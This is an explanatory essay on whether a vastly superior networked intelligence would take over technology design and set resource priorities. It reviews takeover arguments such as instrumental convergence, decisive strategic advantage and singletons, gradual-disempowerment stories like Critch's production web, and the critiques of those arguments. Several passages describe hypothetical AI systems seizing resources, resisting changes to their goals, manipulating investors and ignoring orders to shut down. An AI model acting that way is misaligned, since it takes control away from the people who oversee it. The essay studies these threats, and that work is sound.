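# Whether a Vastly Superior Networked Intelligence Would Take Over Technology Design and Set Resource Priorities

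## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds, or large human organisations, at almost every cognitive task. Writers on the subject often picture a single machine, but it could also be a network of computers, or of computers and the people who use them, joined so closely that together they outperform any one member. If such a network were much better than any ministry, company or university at inventing things and planning their use, people might well leave the design of technology to it. Whether they would also let it choose what to research and build is a separate question, as is what would happen to tools that people operate by hand.

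### Superintelligence and what a network adds

The term "superintelligence" owes much of its present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. It could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They manage tasks that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

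*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out three forms that such a system might take, which Bostrom described in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects. It does best at work that divides into parts, and it improves when it gains members or is better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Each form suits different tasks, but Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could reach the same results.

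A networked intelligence is closest to the collective form and shares its weaknesses. The work must be divisible, the parts spend effort on communicating, and the whole cannot react as quickly as one fast mind. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company reacts no faster than the employee who notices. Any extra intelligence it has went into the store's procedures, perhaps months earlier. Machines would loosen some of these limits. According to the same summary, digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Copies of one program could also share goals and, in some designs, memories, unlike the departments of a city government.

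How much a network gains from extra members is uncertain. In the discussion below the summary, one commenter counted significant advances on four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot absorb most of what their colleagues produce and that money goes to the wrong places. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, answered that the early experiments in that field were simple and that each later one was harder. An informal count is not enough to show which explanation is right. The difference matters here because a well-run network could fix poor organisation but not a shortage of easy discoveries.

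### Where the idea came from

The English novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain" in lectures and essays between 1936 and 1938. It would consist of people and documents, with no thinking machine. Wells wanted a permanent, constantly revised world encyclopaedia that would connect universities and research institutions. In a passage that The Marginalian (2022) reprints, he wrote that it would become "a sort of cerebrum for humanity", with a memory and a perception of current reality for the whole human race.

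Wells was less clear about what the brain would be entitled to do. The preface to *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) calls for a "ruling World Brain" but also rejects dictators, oligarchic parties and class rule. Wells left it to statesmen and administrators to apply the results of social research. In *Mr. Wells's Encyclopaedia*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Wells (1936) denied wanting intellectuals to govern and insisted that no scientific elite was capable of it. Yet Wells (1937) also hoped for "an intellectual authority sufficient to control and direct our collective life". He probably meant that the encyclopaedia would direct people by educating them, since the preface to *World Brain* asks for a stronger public opinion. He still faced the problem, common to any such proposal, of how the best-informed body in the world could guide it without ruling it.

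The British mathematician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

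This argument is about invention and does not show that the machine would choose what to invent. Good's earlier papers kept some of that choice for people. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good expected the machines to offer useful political and economic suggestions as well. They would find it efficient to link up and act as a single machine, since they would not be slowed by speech as human committees are. If they communicated closely enough, Good wrote, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Good thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations,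 because rival machines might come into conflict. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Half a century after Good's first paper on the subject, Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which preceded his book of the same name, repeated the point about the last invention. It added that a superintelligence would be much better than people at planning, strategy, persuasion and manipulation, as well as at inventing. This broader claim is more relevant to setting priorities, since a system that excels at persuasion could change what people want built.

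The idea that a network might become a mind without anyone designing it as one comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which is that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He thought the worldwide use of the internet was advancing faster than any other project for joining human and machine intelligence, and might produce superhuman intelligence first. In his view, system administrators already relied on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

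Vinge also disagreed with Good about control, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge made a more modest and more easily tested observation about ordinary software for group work, which was that automating the rules of order in a political meeting would simply enforce the power of the people who wrote the rules. Bostrom later returned to the waking network in the 2014 book. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom describes the internet as a possible "virtual skull" for a unified super-intellect, something more than the backbone of a loose collective one. A loose network and a unified one could be equally capable, but only the unified one would be a single party that people could hand a decision to.

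### Designing, choosing and turning the valve

Suppose a city has to replace its water system, whose mains are a century old. A networked intelligence has the soil surveys, the leak records and the price of every kind of pipe. It works out the diameter and material of the new mains, the position of the pumps, the treatment method, and an order of digging that keeps the taps running. These are design decisions, meaning choices about how to achieve a given goal. Assume that no engineer in the city could have drawn up plans as good.

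The same money, labour and land could have gone into housing. Putting water before housing is a priority decision, a choice about which goals get researchers, money, energy, land or computing power. The network can inform that choice, perhaps by estimating how many people will fall ill for each year the water work is delayed and how many families will spend another winter in temporary rooms. Somebody still has to decide which harm matters more, and residents who need homes will judge that differently from residents who need clean water.

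Whether greater intelligence would help with setting priorities, as well as with design, depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom's 1998 definition included general wisdom, so a system that met it would presumably be better at finding the right priorities, if some priorities really are better than others. But in another passage in the organism.earth collection, Bostrom denies that a society with greater collective intelligence must be wiser or better off, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right.

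Design instructions can also set priorities. If the city asks for the lowest cost per household, the densest districts will probably get new pipes early and the outlying farms will wait. Whoever wrote that instruction decided the farms' place in the queue without any debate, and perhaps without noticing.

In the old system, each house has a stopcock, so a resident whose kitchen pipe bursts can shut the water off by hand. The new plan could replace the stopcocks with motorised valves that the network opens and closes itself. This would find leaks sooner and waste less water, but if the link failed, a resident with a burst pipe would have no way to shut the water off. Keeping a hand-operated valve costs a little more, and somebody has to decide whether it is worth having.

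All of these choices raise the question of decision rights, a term from the economics of organisations for the recognised authority to make a choice. The person with this authority is often not the one with the most expertise. A surgeon knows far more than the patient about an operation, but the patient may refuse it. In the city, the council might ask the network for several plans and pick one, so that the network supplies expertise but has no right to decide. The council might instead pass a bylaw that lets the network commit the city's money, which gives the network that right as well. Or the council might approve whatever the network recommends, year after year, without reading it, so that the council keeps formal authority but the network's recommendations determine the outcome.

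People worried about that last possibility early on. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) reported the fear that computers' skill at "neat, clean decisions" would tempt people into giving up the important decisions, including moral and social ones. Two years earlier, Good had made the same point jokingly, saying that the machines' suggestions would be effective if they were sensible and came in impressive-looking boxes.

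### Human-scale technology

The stopcock is an example of human-scale technology, which ordinary people can use, understand, repair and control with human bodies, senses and lifespans. This includes a wheel that an adult can turn, a gauge that a person can read by eye, and a craft that someone can learn in a few years and practise for the rest of a working life. A device can be small and still not qualify, like a sealed wristwatch that few owners could repair.

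Two books published in 1973 gave the idea its modern form. In *Small Is Beautiful*, the economist E. F. Schumacher, who had advised Britain's National Coal Board for two decades, argued that equipment should be cheap enough for virtually everyone to obtain, suitable for small-scale use, and compatible with people's need for creative work. Schumacher was thinking mainly of poor countries, where equipping a traditional workplace might cost a symbolic £1 and a modern factory job £1,000. These countries needed a "£100 technology" that was far more productive than the old tools but still within reach of a village. Schumacher called this "intermediate technology", and it meant newly designed equipment rather than traditional tools.

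Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, was concerned with whose purposes a tool serves. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. Industrial tools, in his view, let their designers determine what other people may expect and do. He also described "radical monopoly", in which a product reshapes the surroundings until people can no longer do without it, as cars do when a city spreads too far for walking.

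The two tests can give different results. Illich counted the telephone as convivial because callers choose whom to ring and what to say, even though hardly any of them could repair the exchange. The motorised water valve might also pass Illich's test if residents could open and close it whenever they liked, but it would fail a test of repair. So "keep it human-scale" is an incomplete instruction for the city to give a designer, because a network could satisfy it by preserving people's choices while removing every part they could fix.

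### Four positions

On one view, a superintelligence would take over both design and priorities because it would be more able than anyone else, and it might become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Other writers expect people and institutions to hand control to machines one decision at a time, without anybody seizing power. A third group, including Francis Heylighen, who has a theory of a "global brain", thinks that many systems and people would share the work and that none of them would plan the whole. On the fourth view, machines would do most of the designing while people went on setting the goals.

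## The case that it would take over because it is more able

The first position is that a system that could out-design everyone else would also end up choosing what gets designed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the fullest version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a more confident one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks on the difference in tone in *Instrumental Divergence*. Bostrom hedges most of his claims, while Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Both books are mainly about that danger, but their argument depends on a machine gaining control of resources, which would determine who sets priorities even if nobody died.

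### From better designs to control of priorities

Applied to technology, the argument is that the system would design better than people can, so people would adopt its designs. It would then come to control the energy, machines and money that designing needs, and decide what to use them for.

A superintelligence would design better almost by definition, so the case rests on assuming that such a system can exist and that intelligence matters enough for it to take over. Bostrom traces humanity's dominance to mental faculties only slightly better than those of other species, which allowed culture to accumulate. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of the chapter where he argues this, he infers that much greater intelligence would bring extreme power. A commenter there suggests that a narrower improvement, in storing and passing on information, may have set humans apart. If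 so, the inference is weaker for a single clever machine, though a network would presumably be very good at both.

Bostrom also takes up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, explains that Bostrom treats the rate of growth as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Past a "crossover point", most of the effort comes from the system itself. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, a rough measure of effort, strongly affects its rate of progress. In 2015, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. He has since become more worried, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists him among the pioneers of the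 field who have warned of existential risk from AI.

Adoption requires other people's agreement, which intelligence does not guarantee. A hospital or a power company has to see that a design is better, trust it, and be free to use it. Competition may push them to adopt it, as the second position argues. But the superintelligence Bostrom describes might not need their agreement. He lists six "superpowers" it could have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Technology research is the ability to invent and model advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and to plan their development. With a large enough lead in it, a system could build weapons or a surveillance network that nobody had ordered. One commenter in *Superintelligence 8* describes a more ordinary route, in which a system with a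 basic grasp of the economy sells its inventions and uses the money to buy whatever else it needs.

Control of the inputs is the hardest step to derive from intelligence alone. A system that knew the best use for a power station would still have to be given the station, buy it or take it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes a separate premise that the system has both the cognitive and the physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. Bostrom argues that a clever enough system would find the physical means by persuading people, hiring them or breaking into machines. That is plausible for a system with internet access and some money, but it depends on the system's circumstances as well as its intelligence.

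The last step follows from the one before, because a system that controls the energy and the factories decides what gets made by using them, unless it is following someone else's instructions.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls the lead that would make a takeover possible a "decisive strategic advantage". A commenter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether one project could get that far ahead depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If this takes decades, rivals can copy, buy or steal the advances as they appear, but if it takes days or weeks, the leading project may finish before the next one has properly begun.

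The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts that one project could pull away like this. In his view, intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it. One estimate in Grace's discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need a multiple one hundredth as large. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%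 if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing to own. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The historical examples in that discussion are ambiguous. A few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, but epidemics and many local allies helped them. Another participant answered that an AI could find local allies too. In 1945 the United States alone had atomic bombs and might have used them to dominate the world, but it did not try. A sceptic doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the German invasion. Bostrom thinks human caution explains some of the American restraint. A government facing even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, but a machine that cared only about the size of the prize might accept it.

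A party that used such an advantage to put itself beyond challenge would create a singleton. A singleton need not be a machine. It could also be a world democracy or a set of effectively enforced global norms. It could confine itself to a few rules, such as a ban on building dangerous rival systems, and leave people to decide what to research and how to spend their money. So even if the argument succeeds up to this point, it shows only that the singleton could set every priority. To conclude that a machine in that position would do so, Bostrom needs a claim about the machine's goals.

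### Why systems with harmless goals might want the same things

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from damage and their goals from change, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

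In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but most file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost anything else they want to do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If both theses are true, people who don't know a superintelligence's final goal might still predict that it would collect resources.

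The list needs some adjustment for a network. Bostrom points out that a software agent with exact duplicates may have little reason to preserve any one of them. Keeping the same goals across the copies matters more. A networked intelligence might therefore let people switch off any one machine but still resist a change to its goals. An exception is that an agent might change its own goals to make itself trustworthy, for instance by making it a final goal to honour contracts. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions this case.

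Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument about resources into mathematics. (Soares is the co-author of the 2025 book.) In simplified notation, let R be the resources an agent has, F(R) the set of plans it can carry out with them, and U(p) the score that its goal gives to the result of plan p. The best it can do is

V(R) = the largest U(p) among the plans p in F(R).

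If the agent's resources grow from R to R′, every plan in F(R) is still possible, because the agent can leave the extra resources unused. F(R′) therefore contains every plan in F(R), and perhaps more, so its highest score cannot be lower than the highest score in F(R). This means V(R′) ≥ V(R) for any U.

Take two agents with opposed goals. One wants a lake to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible. Each has 4 units of energy, and one unit pumps enough water to move the level by a centimetre. A nearby plant offers another 6 units. If both agents pump with all the energy they have, the results are these:

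| Who gets the 6 extra units | Pumped in | Pumped out | Change in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0 |
| The agent that wants it high | 10 cm | 4 cm | up 6 cm |
| The agent that wants it low | 4 cm | 10 cm | down 6 cm |
| Each gets half | 7 cm | 7 cm | 0 |

Because the agents disagree completely about the lake, they compete for the same plant. A planner that knew nothing about their goals could still predict that both would want it.

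The inequality is weak, however. An agent that only wanted the lake 4 centimetres higher, and had no opponent, would gain nothing from the plant. The inequality also leaves out what an agent must give up to get the energy. Suppose the agent that wants a high lake is alone, and trying to seize the plant would use up its own 4 units. With an even chance of success, it would raise the lake by 3 centimetres on average, less than the 4 it could get by leaving the plant alone. With a nine-in-ten chance, the average is 5.4 centimetres, so the attempt is worthwhile. Greater ability can therefore make it worthwhile to act on a wish that many agents share.

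Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further by dividing the world into regions, one of which might be where people live. If the agent does not care what happens in that region, can extract more resources there than it spends, and would do better elsewhere with the surplus, then every optimal plan involves doing something to the region. An agent that cares a little about the region will still interfere if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, and it can burn a bit for the energy to change another. If it is indifferent to one region, and enough bits elsewhere still need changing, it burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If it does care about the region, it sets bits there to 1 and burns nearly all the rest.

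Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources elsewhere would give a superintelligence no reason to pass up a surplus nearby, such as the sunlight that falls on a square metre of land, about 10 million joules a day. Some earlier writers had argued that it would leave people alone because there is far more energy in space, or that it would trade with them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only as long as trading brings in more than taking would. This reasoning is sound for the agent they describe, which maximises a single score perfectly and stands outside the world it acts on. A network whose parts have different goals has no single score to maximise, and its members might obstruct one another unless something had already unified them.

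### Gallow's objection and Tarsney's reply

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be like a random draw from all possible desires. He objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that having resources would be useful with the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but he is not trying to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to improve its mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

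One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this claim already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer works for downsides such as boredom or guilt, but less well for the energy and time spent and the risk of failure, which greater ability would reduce for most goals, as in the lake example.

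Gallow then asks what an agent with random desires would tend to choose. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to choose either. With more options, Gallow finds three biases. The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to keep further choices open. An example of the third is a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With five prizes and no reason to expect the agent to prefer any of them, there is a one in five chance that the first is its favourite, so there is a four in five chance that it waits.

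That is close to what Bostrom predicted, but it is not the same as seeking power or even survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, a random agent is likely to play. The bias may also count against killing people, since an agent may face more choices in a world with other decision-makers. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias that Gallow thinks is best supported. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In the online discussion of their paper, one commenter replied that developers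 will probably build systems that preserve their goals anyway, because nobody has a good plan for making very useful ones that do not.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney defines power by the range of results an agent could bring about, where each result is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that makes possible every result another option does, and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

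Real options can rarely be ranked so easily, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the others. An agent that is content with any outcome but one prefers the veto, which guarantees success, to the boost, which succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 60% chance of success, to the veto, which gives it 50%. Nobody can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

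The difficulty disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves any goal at least as well as anything else could, so most agents of this kind would find near-absolute power tempting unless they were already doing very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most predictive for a system within reach of a decisive strategic advantage. Tarsney thinks it may have relatively little predictive value in a crowded world where even the strongest party cannot hope for anything like absolute power. The takeover argument thus depends heavily on the disputed claim that one project could get far ahead.

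### Thorstad on what the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad objects that even if many agents would pursue some power, the argument works only if they would pursue so much that people permanently lose control. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Discussing Gallow's paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, since it may also care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

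Much of Thorstad's paper examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In Thorstad's example, an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right, or shut down for good. The rooms contain several states to move between, while shutdown is a single state that never changes. If we give each state a reward and then swap the rewards around in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting arrangements favour entering a room as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care about the long run would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

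Thorstad argues that the theorem does not support the conjecture. Power in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could seek that in order to help humanity or save the whales. Thorstad also objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose that engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same count, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Either they would do so, and engineers could easily remove the danger, or they would recognise the trick, and counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

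Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, however many others it could have had in theory. A person who wants to help an old woman across the road could have wanted to rob her, but upbringing makes that unlikely, and thinking of ten more crimes would not make it more likely. Training might do the same for a machine. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence, because a system's answer may differ from what it would do with real means and a strong incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison with upbringing. They say that developers grow AI systems by training them and do not specify what they will want, so the results are likely to be strange. This disagreement is about how training works, so no theorem about random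 goals can resolve it. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence thesis, does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

### If the superintelligence is obedient

Suppose training produces a superintelligence that does only what people ask. Bostrom's book discusses an "oracle", which answers questions, and a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next. Either could design every pump, reactor and vaccine while a parliament decided how many of each to build. Machines would then have taken over design without gaining any authority over priorities.

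Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for this, since they name choosing the right goals as one way to avoid the danger. If people in the lake example had reserved the plant's 6 units for a hospital, an agent that valued respecting their decision at more than 6 centimetres of water would leave the energy alone. But that fixed value would fail if the agent later found a way to gain 60 centimetres from the same plant. The more inventive the agent became, the more it would have to forgo, so its respect for people's decisions would need to grow with its ability or be unconditional.

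Literal obedience creates another problem. Brundage compares Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie that gives people what they asked for rather than what they later wish they had asked for. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a system told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete on heroin drips. A less extreme system would still have to decide whatever its instructions left open, such as how much steel, land or electricity to devote to ending malaria.

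It also matters whom an obedient system obeys. If one company or government gave the orders, any decisive strategic advantage would belong to that organisation, which could use it to form a singleton run by people. Everyone outside the organisation might then have as little say over research and resources as they would if the machine set its own priorities.

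## The case that control would pass to machines step by step

On the second view, companies, governments and individuals hand over a decision whenever a machine makes it better, faster or more cheaply, and each handover makes sense to whoever agrees to it. After enough handovers, people no longer decide what to design or fund, although owners and ministers keep their titles. Unlike the takeover argument, this view doesn't require one system to get far ahead of everyone else. Nor does it require any machine to want power. In the example of the city with the old water mains, the council approves the network's recommendations without reading them, and on this view most other institutions end up doing the same.

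The argument does not depend on instrumental convergence, because people give the resources away. However, a machine that did seek resources could get them more easily in such a world.

### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives an early version of this case and suggests that a sudden takeover by a malicious machine is probably the wrong picture. It starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. A campaign can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use it to work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that takes an understanding of why one choice leads to better results than another. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Institutions already favour measurable goals, and machine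 learning would widen the gap between progress on these goals and on the others by searching through a huge number of ways to reach the measurable ones.

A health ministry could run into this problem when it sets research priorities. If it wants healthier citizens but tells a system to maximise the number of approved drugs, the system may direct funding according to that number rather than the ministry's goal. The result may be hundreds of slight variations on existing drugs and nothing for a rare disease.

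For a while people would notice such failures and correct the measures. Christiano expects the corrections to become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would automate them too and judge the results by yet another measure. Investors would still own shares in profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. People might never all agree at any one time that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time.

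The second half of the essay adds machines with aims of their own. Training rewards good performance, so a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Such systems might stay useful until a war or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order one day and find that the automated forces ignore it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems like this, but the argument in the first half of the essay does not depend on them.

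### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes how control of a whole economy might pass to machines in the same way. In the story, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Once robotic manufacturers join this group, which Critch calls the "production web", it can operate with no input from outside firms.

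At first people benefit. Goods are very cheap, and the workers whom the software replaces leave with generous retirement packages. Each firm roughly maximises production in its sector, but its real objective is a mass of trained parameters that nobody can read. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the web is harming their long-term interests, they depend on its factories and cannot stop them. The firms go on using up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which machines don't need.

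Two versions of the story differ in which decisions people give up first. In one, software takes over management, including the choice of investments, and later produces an assistant for engineers. In the other, it takes over engineering first, and one of the firms then develops a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next. Both versions end with machines doing both jobs. If Critch is right, having machines design while people set priorities would be a temporary stage. But the second handover happens in these stories because Critch wrote it in, so they do not show that a firm with automated engineers would have to automate its investment decisions too.

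Critch calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process, because it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting or shutting down one company's software would achieve little if its competitors kept theirs. Critch would rather reduce the competitive pressure itself.

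In a further version, governments require the firms to report what they spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion machine workers, they cannot undo it, because the workers could stop them and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it.

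The story is weakest on what happens to the owners' wishes. A firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also be fast and highly automated, but shareholders need food and air, so the software should put some effort into securing both. One possible answer is that the board told the software to stop consulting it because meetings slowed the firm down. The board might prefer that all firms slow down together but be unable to get the others to agree.

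### What human approval might cost

A simple example shows how strong this pressure could be. Two firms start with $100 million each. Every round of investment earns 4%, and both firms reinvest everything. At firm A, people approve each round, which limits it to two rounds a year. Firm B lets software decide and completes four. Firm A therefore grows by 1.04² − 1, or 8.2%, a year, and firm B by 1.04⁴ − 1, or 17.0%.

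| | Firm A (people approve) | Firm B (software decides) | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100m | $100m | 50% |
| After 5 years | $148m | $219m | 60% |
| After 10 years | $219m | $480m | 69% |

Firm A has more than doubled in size, and nobody has taken anything from it. But its board now controls less than a third of the two firms' combined capital, so it has less say in what that capital is used to build.

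The example assumes that human approval only adds delay. If human judgement raised the return on each round from 4% to 8.2%, firm A would keep up. Firm B would also lose its whole lead if, at the end of the decade, one bad project that people would have rejected destroyed about 54% of its capital. Human approval therefore makes a firm less competitive only when the delay reduces its growth more than the prevented mistakes would have.

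People could give up approval and still receive the benefits. Suppose a third firm lets software decide but pays out 25% of each round's gain to support people. It grows by 3% a round and reaches $326 million after ten years, well behind firm B. If it pays out only 1% of the gain, it reaches $473 million, and even after a century firm B would be only about 17% larger. In a very rich economy, a small share of output might feed and house everyone. If so, competition could take most investment decisions away from people without starving them, which makes the end of the production web story less likely than its middle.

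### Three trillion dollars in commitments

Competition already directs a great deal of money towards AI. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of the future spending that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to by late October 2026. The total consists of $1.3 trillion in future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is rough, because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is for things other than data centres. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) describes a separate Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3 trillion, which covers seven companies and counts only commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets.

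The companies are spending at this rate even though it hurts them now. According to Stanciuc, the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off. In February, one analyst told Fortune (2026) that the big vendors were in "a game of leapfrog", and another said that shareholders wanted returns instead of more investment. Fear of falling behind is a reasonable explanation for continuing to spend despite such complaints, but the companies may also expect very large profits. The spending figure is therefore good evidence that rivalry affects where resources go, but it does not measure how much.

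People run these companies and sign the leases. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that the company expected to keep "investing aggressively". The spending total is not evidence that machines are directing the money, because it would be the same whether software had recommended every site or none. A figure could show control passing to machines only if it counted decisions that people no longer make or can no longer reverse. The 30-year leases come slightly closer because they bind managers who have not yet been hired, but people chose to sign them.

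### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human labour and cooperation. That reason weakens as machines replace both. This could explain why an economy would stop serving its people, which competition alone does not.

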